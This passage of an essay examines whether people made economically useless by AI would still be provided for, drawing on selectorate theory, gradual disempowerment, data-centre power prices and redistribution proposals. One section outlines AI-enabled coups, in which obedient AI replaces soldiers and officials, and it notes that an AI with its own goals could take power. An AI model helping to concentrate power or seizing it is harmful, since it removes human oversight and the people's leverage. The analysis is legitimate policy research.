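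However, the people such a ruler rewards are not necessarily the ones who keep the machines running. A security chief who does no technical work might be able to topple the ruler, so he would get a house and the best doctors. The technician belongs to the coalition only if the ruler could not stay in power without her work. If someone else could replace the pump by the afternoon, she would get just enough to keep her in the job. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that rewards would go to the people who could endanger the ruler, a group that would only partly overlap with the useful workers.

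The theory also doesn't predict that a ruler would cut every public good at once. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are especially interested in public goods that help people organise, including free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly. When revolution threatens, a ruler can either provide more public goods, so that people have less to be angry about, or take these freedoms away, so that a revolt is less likely to succeed. They found that governments with oil money or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while governments without such income tended to provide more and become more democratic. Critics found a fault in the statistics behind some earlier tests of the theory. Its originators accepted the point but maintained that the size of the coalition still predicts what governments provide.

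If revenue from AI worked like oil money, a threatened ruler would have good reason to close newspapers, but closing pharmacies might only give people another reason to revolt. A retired teacher who needs insulin could then keep getting it for as long as the ruler had reason to fear a revolt.

### How few supporters a ruler could need

Rulers would like to need fewer supporters, but the supporters usually resist because any of them might lose their place. A ruler who wants to drop some of them therefore has to do it by surprise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who called Iraq's leading officials to a meeting in July 1979, days after becoming president. He read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one by one, and armed guards removed those who were reluctant to leave. The regime later executed 22 of the 68. The officials who remained cheered loudly once they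 realised they had survived.

AI could let a ruler shrink the coalition much further. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Until now, anyone taking over a country needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep it running, and these people could stop a coup if enough of them refused. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only a few people, those few would no longer need to share anything with soldiers or officials. The coalition might consist of whoever could change the AI's instructions, plus any workers who could shut it down and could not be replaced quickly.

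Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to agree before an army acted, which would help someone plotting a coup. But code could restrict an AI army more tightly than social norms restrict human soldiers. That might protect a legitimate government, though it would equally protect a ruler who already controlled the army's permissions.

A ruler who relied on AI alone would also risk losing power to it if it had goals of its own. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and cannot easily also use other people to keep it in check. A careful ruler might therefore keep some human guards and engineers, and would have to reward them well.

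The AI might also refuse to help, as some soldiers would, but Drago thought this unlikely by default. When a reader argued that developers should not aim for AI that simply takes orders from its owners, he replied that a system which refused to help concentrate wealth and power would be hard to sell to the companies likely to pursue them.

### Acting while people still have leverage

In a democracy, voters could act before their work lost its value and require the government to keep providing for them. Drago and Laine see this as one of the main ways to avoid being abandoned, and they point to Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They also want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that people keep some economic power to back up their votes. Plans for sharing the income from AI would depend on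 the same voters.

Several readers were more pessimistic. One argued that democracy depends on governments needing large numbers of workers and soldiers, so the vote might not last long once governments stopped needing them. Another suggested that the powerful could abandon one group at a time while promising everyone else that they were safe. Those still in work might then tolerate the loss of the teacher's pension, much as the officials in Baghdad cheered when somebody else's name was on the list. Societies might have little time to respond. In an early version of the argument, Drago expected them to be locked into an outcome one to five years after AI that was better and cheaper than people at most work became widely available.

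People without a vote might still threaten to revolt, and some autocrats have built welfare states in response to such threats. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that people should not rely on this, because the ruler would still have an incentive to neglect them and could go back to repression once the danger had passed. Like Borretti, they also expect AI surveillance and drones to make an uprising hopeless.

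Their point about rulers going back on concessions also applies to laws that voters pass early enough. A law that guarantees insulin to everyone protects the teacher only while someone can make the government obey it. Drago and Laine therefore strongly emphasize keeping people economically useful, though one reader found it very hard to think of any technology that would keep them useful once AI could do the work alone.

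### Whether rivals would compete for people's support

In selectorate theory, a challenger tries to win over some of the ruler's essential supporters. In an election, this means offering something to millions of voters, so parties might compete to give teachers better pensions. Rivals whose strength came from data centres and drones would compete for engineers and electricity instead.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, describes work by MacInnes and co-authors on how a change in weapons spread power more widely. In the Bronze Age, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have the best weapons, and power was concentrated in that elite. Once people learned to work iron, whole armies could carry good weapons, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI weapons that needed few people could reverse that change, and rivals for power would then have little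 reason to seek popular support.

Competition between countries could also discourage generosity. A government that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind one that let its companies spend the money on more chips. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist these incentives for a long time. But they doubt that abundance alone would end the pressure, because greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. A single world power could end the rivalry, but nobody could remove that power if it became corrupt. They have more hope for new ways of coordinating that AI might make possible, but expect these to arrive only after AI has begun to replace workers.

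One reader thought this rivalry undermined the comparison with oil altogether. An oil state can live off its wells, but an AI company would always have rivals building something stronger or cheaper and would have to spend everything it earned on keeping up, so its owners could never live off the income. The reader thought ordinary people might fare even worse as a result, because companies in such a race would have no reason to spare the small plots where people grow food to survive.

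## The view that competition would price people out without anyone deciding it

A company in such a race could buy the plots where people grow food at prices that no small farmer could match. Everyone involved could obey the law and wish the farmers well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They assume that AI improves gradually and that no AI plots to take over, but they still think people could eventually become unable to feed themselves.

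### From lost jobs to unaffordable food

The process begins when firms replace workers with AI to stay in business. If a haulage company keeps human dispatchers while its competitors switch to software that plans routes better and works all night, it loses customers until it switches or closes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe people a minimum wage and social security contributions, and owe almost nothing comparable for software. Some of the damage would come before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to read X-rays within ten years has little reason to become a radiologist, and the resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

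Economists often reply that there is always some wage at which hiring a person is profitable. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, accepts this in principle. But in an August 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they produce. He said that companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. He thinks that even a society that loved people would come to see it as irresponsible for a hospital to let a human perform surgery.

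Once firms stop paying wages, households have less to spend, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Producers then sell to the customers who still have money, increasingly firms that run AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect this shift to be gradual and uneven. Goods that take a lot of land or energy would become more expensive first, and some might later disappear from sale.

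Medicines could disappear in a similar way. Suppose an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run, however much it makes. With a million customers, it can cover its costs by charging each $100. If only 100,000 can still pay, it has to charge each $1,000, and some of them will drop out too.

Kulveit and colleagues expect thinking to be cheap in such an economy, so the retired teacher might get excellent medical advice from an AI but be unable to afford the insulin it recommended. Of the four necessities, schooling would probably be the easiest to keep, because software could do much of the teaching. Food would be harder because it needs land.

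### A small market for electricity

Suppose a town has a fixed supply of 1,000 units of electricity a month, and 100 households that each spend $40 a month on it. If nobody else is buying, the price settles at $4 a unit and every household gets 10 units. A household needs at least 5 units to run its fridge, lights and heating.

Then a data centre connects to the same supply. Its owner can earn $10 from each unit and has to pay almost that much, because competitors would otherwise buy the electricity. At $10 a unit, a household's $40 buys 4 units, which is less than it needs. The data centre uses the other 600. If better software later raises its earnings to $40 a unit, each household can afford only one.

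Higher incomes might not solve the problem. If every household in the town tripled its electricity budget from $40 to $120 while the price rose from $4 to $40 a unit, each could buy only 3 units instead of 10. People would be switching off their fridges despite having more money.

But the higher price goes to the power company, which takes in $10,000 a month at $10 a unit instead of $4,000. If the households owned the company in equal shares, each would receive $60 of the extra $6,000. With that and its original $40, each household could still buy all 10 units it used before. The same is true at $40 a unit, because the households' income from the company rises with the price.

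Competition prices out people who own too little of the scarce resource, or of the businesses bidding for it, and who get no help from people who own enough. A family that owns its farmland can keep feeding itself from it, however much a data centre developer offers, as long as it can keep the land.

### Whether property would protect people

Duvenaud's interviewer similarly objected that if people own all the AIs, the profits go to them and they should end up richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that such protections are a good idea but more fragile than they seem. He compared the owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. He said something similar was already happening with AI, because most of the big AI companies were still private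 and ordinary people could not buy their shares.

The comparison supports only part of Duvenaud's case. As he understands it, the aristocrats lost their position and ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer, but they did not go hungry.

He expects the early years to be comfortable for most people too, with cheap services and luxury apartments. The danger would come after the economy had doubled so many times that land or power became scarce again. By then, people might legally own a huge machine economy that they neither ran nor understood, and he doubts that those running it would keep respecting their claims. AIs might also have gained the right to own property. He returned to the erosion of property rights in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

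A government could tax people off their land without confiscating it. Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes by saying they encourage older owners to leave houses that are too big for them and make room for families. If an acre could earn $1 million a year as the site of a data centre, a tax of 1 percent of that income would cost the family living there $10,000 a year. Some people might even call the family selfish for staying, arguing that digital minds would make better use of the land.

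The interviewer thought that people would have secured some part of the Earth for themselves by then, especially since AIs could find far more resources in space. Duvenaud compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows house by house, whoever lives at the edge has a strong reason to clear the next strip of trees. He concluded that good outcomes probably need strong global coordination, and that people would have to help create it before they lost their influence.

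In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the chief of staff of the AI company Mechanize discusses why AIs might leave human property rights in place. One reason is that businesses rely on the same laws as everyone else. If a court could take a family's land because someone else would use it more productively, it could take a company's data centre for the same reason. This argument is weaker if the powerful can make a rule that applies only to people who produce nothing. Many countries have had laws that singled out particular groups in this way.

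Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would eventually lose even a small income. A small share of a vastly larger economy could be plenty, as long as the prices of food and power had not risen faster than the economy had grown.

### How the economy, the state and culture could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways, though people often expect governments to correct markets and public opinion to correct governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape the law and attitudes to smoking.

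Fixing one problem can also create another. If parliament taxes AI companies to pay for everyone's pension, the retired teacher can buy his insulin again, but he now depends on a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes. If the companies then threaten to leave unless the tax is cut, ministers have more reason to listen to them than to him.

Duvenaud also thinks a basic income would make politics harsher. In extracts from the interview published by its host, Rob Wiblin, he compares people who depend on a fixed pot of money to baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one gets, the others lose. He expects that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, any party in power would restrict protest to keep the state working. He admits that people might instead campaign together for larger payments, which would help them all.

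Culture might not restrain this process either. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it usually declined along with its followers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation whatever happened to the people who believed them. People who got their news, advice and company from AI might also change their minds about who deserves support.

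But AI could also help people notice the danger and organise against it, which Duvenaud calls the biggest reason for hope. He worries that people can fail to cooperate even when they all see a disaster coming, as before the First World War, and that governments might allow civilians only restricted versions of AI. He doesn't claim to know which of these forces would prove stronger. Wiblin's summary still puts Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. By doom Duvenaud means the destruction of much of what humanity values, so the figure is not an estimate of how likely people are to starve.

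### Data centres and household bills so far

Data centres already compete with households for electricity, although on a small scale. They used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. In a later report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency puts their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world total. Their share is much higher in some places, such as Virginia, where they draw over 20 percent of the state's electricity, according to the technology industry group NetChoice.

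Data centres have had a small effect on household bills, and may even have lowered them. EPRI (2026), an electricity research institute, reports that a doubling of data-centre capacity lowered American residential prices by roughly 4 percent between 2015 and 2024. This is likely because much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so each customer pays less of it when a large new customer joins. But the data end before the most recent surge in construction.

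Researchers at Rutgers University compared New Jersey postal areas with data centres to areas that had similar utility bills beforehand. They estimated an increase of about $0.90 a month, which was not statistically significant (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). They also looked at whole utility territories, the level at which companies set their rates. One estimate was an increase of $0.35 a month and another was a fall of $2.00, and Rutgers Bloustein School reports no significant effect.

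The strain is greater in wholesale electricity markets. A University of Southern California study, as summarised by the National Center for Energy Analytics, found that local grid congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the price in the year after an area's first data centre opened. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $2 more a month if the whole increase reached its bill.

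The clearest example of a price jump is in PJM, the largest American grid, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) shows that the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 from one auction to the next, and that later auctions ended between $325 and $334 even with price caps. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the grid's independent monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres. Many of these data centres may never draw any power. According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres in the previous auction, of which $6.2 billion was for ones not yet built.

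A ninefold jump in this price does not raise bills ninefold, because capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of what a household pays (PJM, 2026). Still, the auctions resemble the example of the town in that demand grew faster than anyone could build power plants, and other customers had to share the cost.

There is less evidence about land. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that rents have risen nearly 50 percent in Abilene, a Texas city with a very large AI campus. He doesn't show how much of the rise the campus caused. If construction workers drove rents up, rents could also fall when those workers leave.

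### More power plants, or rules that put households first

The supply of electricity isn't fixed. If a company could build plants that supplied the town at $6 a unit, the price could not stay at $10 for long, and at $6 each household could buy more than the 5 units it needs. The IEA says new demand can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity.

This is a good reply to fears about the next few years, except where construction is slow. PJM's July auction, for example, was the third in a row that failed to secure enough future supply. It is a weaker reply to Duvenaud, who has in mind an economy that keeps doubling. If data centres used 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and their use then doubled five times while supply stayed the same, they would need 96 percent of that supply. Supply would grow too, but new power plants need space, and the Earth's surface is limited.

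Governments could also reserve electricity for households. Texas took a step towards this on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) quotes him as saying "Texans must come first". Companies had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more.

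Much of that demand was speculative. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed only 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its top category, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The state also stopped issuing environmental permits to data centres that month, but resumed in November before ERCOT had finished the audit. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. Texas law also requires large new users to accept disconnection in an emergency, as Kern describes.

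Texas therefore put households ahead of data centres that could have paid more, which is the opposite of what the scenario requires. It did so while the threat from data centres was still largely a forecast and politicians still needed votes. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

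Protecting households could become more expensive as AI improves. Suppose the council in the example town reserves 500 units for households, just enough for their needs. When a unit earns the data centre $10, the rule stops it from buying 100 units it otherwise would have, at a cost of $1,000 a month. When a unit earns $40, the data centre loses 400 units and $16,000 a month. A neighbouring town without such a rule could attract the data centre and the taxes it pays. But the town could also easily afford $16,000 if AI had made everything else there far more productive.

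### Who would buy what the machines make?

Many people think an economy could not get rid of its workers because they are also its customers. If nobody earned wages, nobody could buy cars or holidays, so the companies that replaced their workers would go bankrupt.

If people lost their wages, companies that sell cars or holidays would lose customers, but no single company would have a reason to keep paying wages. A supermarket that kept 1,000 unneeded employees on $30,000 a year would spend $30 million, and would get back only what those employees spent in its own shops. Every company would benefit if the others kept their workers, but each would still save money by replacing its own.

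Spending doesn't all have to come from households, either. Suppose households spend 70 in an economy of 100, and firms and governments spend the other 30. If household spending falls to 10 while firms and governments raise theirs to 200, the economy more than doubles, to 210. A mining company could sell copper to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells the mining company better ways to find copper. The owners could spend their profits on mansions and rockets, or on more mines and data centres. Governments could buy weapons. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost all its activity to running AI.

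Firms already account for a lot of demand. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects the figure to rise by 75 percent in 2026. Investment by five of these companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

However, they are investing largely because they expect to sell AI to people, or to businesses that serve people. The IEA warns that the growth of data centres will depend on what investors expect to earn from them. If wages collapsed before companies had found other customers, those expectations could collapse too, slowing construction. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect a difficult transition than to think an economy without ordinary consumers is impossible. Even a crash that stopped the data centres would not restore people's wages, and it could wipe out the shares that the teacher's pension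 depends on.

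## The view that people would be provided for even if their work were worth little

People who lose their wages can still live well if they have enough income from other sources. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still make most people vastly better off. They accept the scenario's condition that work would earn less than a person needs to live on, but deny that people would have no other way to get necessities. People also live on investments, rents, pensions and welfare. They argue that wages are a good guide to living standards today only because most people get most of their income from work.

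The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They end the essay by stating their goal, "to realize this future as soon as possible", and inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest in people welcoming automation is a reason to check their evidence closely, but not to dismiss it.

### What richer countries have done so far

Their first piece of evidence is the decline of child labour. In farming societies, children often began helping at five, because families could not afford to let them sit idle. Machines such as the mechanical reaper and the power loom then raised output so much that families could manage without their children's wages. Countries set up public schools and largely outlawed child labour.

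Barnett and colleagues also point to government spending on pensions, health care, disability support and other social programmes. In developed countries, this spending rose from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They argue that if the rich could block redistribution, progressive income taxes would not exist and these programmes would not be the largest items in most government budgets.

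They compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce but most welfare goes only to citizens. A Qatari citizen can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, all of humanity would be in the citizens' position, with trillions of digital workers and robots in place of the migrants. If American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would take around $40 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces now.

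This evidence is weaker than it looks when applied to people whose work will never be needed again. Schooling made children more productive as adults, so it is explained equally well by Drago and Laine's theory that governments invest in people who will pay taxes. Pensions are better evidence, because most retired people don't go back to work. But retired people vote, and younger voters expect to retire one day. The rich have failed to abolish redistribution in countries that depend on everyone else's work and taxes, but they might succeed once that dependence ended.

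Qatar shows that support can depend on citizenship rather than usefulness, contrary to the scenario's service test. The retired teacher would do well under such a system if his government controlled enough of the AI. A poor family in a country without any AI companies would get nothing from it. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation might "perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, but most people live elsewhere.

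### What it would cost to provide for everyone

The World Bank classes people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. Our World in Data's *Poverty gap index at $3 a day* (2026) explains that these are international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The measure therefore allows for lower prices in poor countries, and it also counts food that farmers grow for themselves.

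According to NL4WorldBank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?*, over 830 million people are below this line. Even if none of them had any income, bringing them all up to $3 a day would cost about $910 billion a year. That is about 0.5 percent of world output, which is roughly 170 trillion international dollars a year. If output were ten times larger, it would be 0.05 percent.

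The true shortfall is smaller, because everyone must consume something to survive. If these people had $2 a day on average, about $300 billion would fill the gap. Our World in Data's *Total shortfall from extreme poverty* warns that such sums are not the actual cost of ending poverty, because they leave out the cost of delivering the money and any effect on people's behavior.

Governments also rarely know exactly what each household lives on. If officials cannot tell a family that is $2 short from one that is ten cents short, they have to pay both $2 to be sure the first gets enough. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues allowed for this problem in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025), using household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poor live. They estimate that cutting the poverty rate there from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year, or 5.5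 times the shortfall it would remove. Doing the same for the whole world would cost about 0.3 percent of world output, or $318 billion according to Stanford GSB. These totals are in ordinary dollars, so they are not comparable with the international dollars above, but the share of output is similarly small.

Three dollars a day, though, is much less than the cost of a healthy diet, even before paying for insulin, reliable electricity and a school. The American poverty line, about $27 a day, is a better test of whether people could afford all four. Paying that amount to all eight billion people would cost about 79 trillion international dollars a year, which is nearly half of today's world output but less than 5 percent of an output ten times larger. Rich countries already spend a much larger share of their GDP than that on social programmes.

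The calculation assumes that necessities do not become more expensive relative to everything else. If competition from data centres for land and power raised the prices of food and electricity tenfold relative to other goods, the same payment would again take nearly half of world output. Otherwise, Barnett and colleagues are right that an automated economy could easily afford to support everyone.

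### Being able to pay and being willing to

The world can already afford to end extreme poverty. *New estimates of the cost of ending poverty and its global distribution* (2024) puts the cost at $67 billion a year, even lower than Sahoo and colleagues do. That is 0.12 percent of the income of the rich members of the OECD, which have not paid it. A tenfold rise in output would make that share ten times smaller, but it is already small.

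Progress against extreme poverty has also slowed. UDLAP's *March 2026 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform* (2026) reports that 10.4 percent of people were extremely poor in 2024 and that the World Bank projects 10.0 percent for 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) warns that more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today unless income per person grows faster. Mahler, an economist at the bank, writes that more than half of the world's poor live in places where poverty is not falling.

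Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* reports that the poorest half of the world's people increased their share of consumer spending from 7 percent in 2000 to 12 percent in 2025. This is some evidence that people would be provided for, but generosity is probably not the main reason for the increase. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have been catching up because modern equipment made their many workers far more productive. If machines can do the work alone, a country gains little from having many workers, and the catching up slows or stops. The World Bank's 2026 report recommends more and better jobs as a way out of poverty, and AGI would close that route.

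The poorest countries also could not replace those jobs with welfare from their own taxes. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites Hoy and Sumner's finding that countries producing less than $2,000 per person a year would have to tax income above $10 a day at more than 50 percent just to end extreme poverty. People in these countries would depend on foreign governments they cannot vote out, so the record of redistribution within rich democracies offers them little reassurance.

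### Whether people own enough to live on

Barnett and colleagues think that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement once automation had made the world much richer. But many people own very little. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* reports that the poorest half of the world's people hold 2 percent of its wealth, while the richest tenth hold three-quarters. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the poorest half.

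Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the average holding in the world's poorer half at about $7,550. At a return of 5 percent a year, that brings in roughly $1 a day. Returns could be much higher in an automated economy, and at 50 percent it would bring in about $10 a day, enough to lift its owner out of extreme poverty. But $7,550 is an average, and many people in the poorer half own less or are in debt.

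Whether people would be provided for also depends on what they own. Trammell and Patel report that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent have no shares. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or chips, so its value would not rise much with automation. The companies likely to gain most are often closed to small investors, as Duvenaud also pointed out, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. A family that owns its home at least has somewhere to live, but the home won't provide money for food if nobody wants to rent a room in it.

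Trammell and Patel expect the gap between owners to keep widening. At present, capital becomes less profitable as it accumulates, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Well-equipped workers, meanwhile, become more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, owners can add more of both without being limited by the number of workers. Nearly all income then goes to owners, and those who save most and earn the highest returns get steadily richer than everyone else.

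The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise it to about 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same share of their income and earned the same return.

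Extreme inequality does not necessarily leave anyone hungry, because a small share of a much larger economy can still be plenty. Trammell and Patel mostly describe relative disempowerment, which Barnett and colleagues could accept. But Trammell and Patel's essay also suggests how people who start with enough could end up destitute. Today, someone who spends all her savings on an operation can go back to work and rebuild them. Without wages, she could never rebuild them, and her children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital.

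### Ways to pay people who do not work

In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, Kuttner (October 2026) retells a parable by the economist Wassily Leontief in which the economy is so automated that only one worker remains, and her job is to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth and what everyone else would do for a living. Kuttner thinks the wealth from AI is already going almost entirely to a few people worth more than $100 billion each. The main proposals for changing this differ in what they would give people and who would pay.

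A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Because it also goes to people who don't need it, it would cost around $895 billion a year in the 23 countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied, compared with $170 billion for targeted payments. But a ruler could more easily use targeted payments to reward supporters, because someone has to decide who qualifies.

The money would usually come from taxes, and most governments in rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend that governments replace that revenue by taxing consumption while people are still the main consumers. Suppose the owner of a data centre spends $9,000 a month and the retired teacher spends $1,000. A 20 percent tax on spending raises $2,000. If the government splits that equally between them, the owner is $800 a month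 worse off and the teacher $800 better off. The owner pays even if all his income comes from capital, and the tax does not discourage him from investing in useful machines.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to other proposed taxes. A tax on robot cleaning or on the text a chatbot produces for a household works like a sales tax, and governments could collect it the same way. A yearly tax on every robot or AI chip would discourage companies from buying them, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep that tax for later.

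That later stage comes if AI systems use most of the economy's output for their own purposes, so that human spending is too small to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxation at this stage to harvesting, because people have to balance what they take from the AI's growing capital now against what will be left to take later. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. At 4 percent, if the AI's capital grew from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, people would take 48 and leave 1,152 to grow. When people are less willing to wait for a much richer future, the best rate in one of the paper's examples rises to about 11 percent.

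The model is based on the assumption that a government can make the AI pay. If the AI also controlled the police and the power stations, calculating the best rate would be pointless.

Korinek and Lockwood also cite Korinek and Juelfs, who find that it makes sense for governments to pay only people who work only if working benefits people in ways they overlook when deciding whether to work. A government that wanted to maximise welfare would therefore have no reason to withhold food from someone merely because his work was worthless.

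Public ownership of shares would give people an income from AI without a new tax every year. A government could use tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies and hold them in a sovereign wealth fund, like the one Norway built with its oil money. Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise in advance to share exceptional profits, so its shareholders would pay. Universal Basic Capital would give every person shares of their own, which a government would have to buy or require companies to issue.

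Shares work as insurance because they become more valuable if AI replaces workers and wages fall. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages. This works best if people get the shares early, because they will cost far more once investors are sure that AI will replace workers. But a government that holds the shares for everyone could stop paying the dividends, and people who hold their own could sell them in an emergency and have none left.

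A right to compute would give everyone a share of the computing capacity that AI runs on, to use or rent out. The government could buy this capacity with tax revenue or require data centres to set some aside, in effect a tax in the form of computing time. The teacher could use his share to get medical advice, but he would have to rent it out to pay for insulin. If data centres multiplied faster than the demand for them, the rent might buy very little. With cash or shares in a broad range of companies, he would depend less on the price of one product.

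According to the note published with Korinek and Lockwood's paper, Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

### Whether governments could collect the taxes

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax large fortunes at higher rates than small ones and, in particular, to tax large inheritances and add to small ones. They think redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But companies can avoid a tax by moving new investment abroad, and automation would let them do this faster.

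Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one raises its tax. If she earns 5 percent a year and puts all of the profit into the other country, she will need almost ten years to have twice as much there. If she earns 100 percent, she will need less than a year. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers. Governments would have to agree on a common tax, and a country that refused might attract so much capital that the others could no longer pressure it.

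Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as their work mattered. If the tax led firms to buy fewer machines, each worker would produce and earn less. He also doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero, as Trammell and Patel assume. His objection to the tax is mainly about timing, since workers whose wages had already collapsed would have little more to lose from it.

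Land and other natural resources cannot be moved abroad to avoid taxes. Trammell and Patel say these resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, too little for taxes on them to prevent extreme inequality. The revenue would still be enough for necessities. If output were ten times larger and the share stayed the same, taxing nearly all of this income would just about pay everyone in the world $27 a day, the American poverty line. If data centres later made land scarce and expensive, the tax would raise more money as food prices rose. But governments would have to share the revenue across borders, which they have shown little willingness to do.

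Someone must also be able to make governments keep paying. Trammell and Patel reject the idea that people lose all power once nobody needs their work, because the ability to cause destruction can also give people power. As an extreme example, they mention that a worker could blackmail the rich by threatening to release a virus. They hope societies can find safer ways to spread power deliberately, just as people go to the gym after physical work has disappeared. They don't describe what those ways would be, which is what the teacher would most need to know.

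### Trading with AIs

Barnett thinks people could live well even among AIs that had their own goals and were collectively much more powerful. People would own land, businesses and investments, and could trade these, or the income from them, for what the AIs produced. Retired people already live this way. He also points out that every individual is helpless against the rest of humanity combined, yet most people do not live in fear of it, because the law protects them. He expects laws could protect people from AIs in a similar way.

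Like Duvenaud, Barnett uses the aristocracy as an example, but draws a more cheerful conclusion, because most other people gained from the Industrial Revolution. He thinks AIs might deserve moral consideration too, so a future in which they had most of the power could still be good.

His critics expect AIs to invest better than people and eventually own almost everything. That doesn't show that people would go hungry, since a person's wealth can grow while someone else's grows faster. The critics raise a more serious objection when they ask whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. If AIs settled their own disputes by other means, they would no longer rely on the same laws as people, and could drop the ones that protect people without putting themselves at risk.

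### A separate human economy

People who could not find work in the AI economy might still work for one another, provided they kept the land, energy and tools to do so. If machine-made bread were too expensive for them, a human baker would have plenty of customers, and if it were cheap enough, they could buy it.

People whose work is worth little might still have something to sell to the rich. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls some goods "human-intrinsic", meaning that customers want them partly because a person provides them. He gives the example of a concert, where some people would want human musicians even if robots could play just as well.

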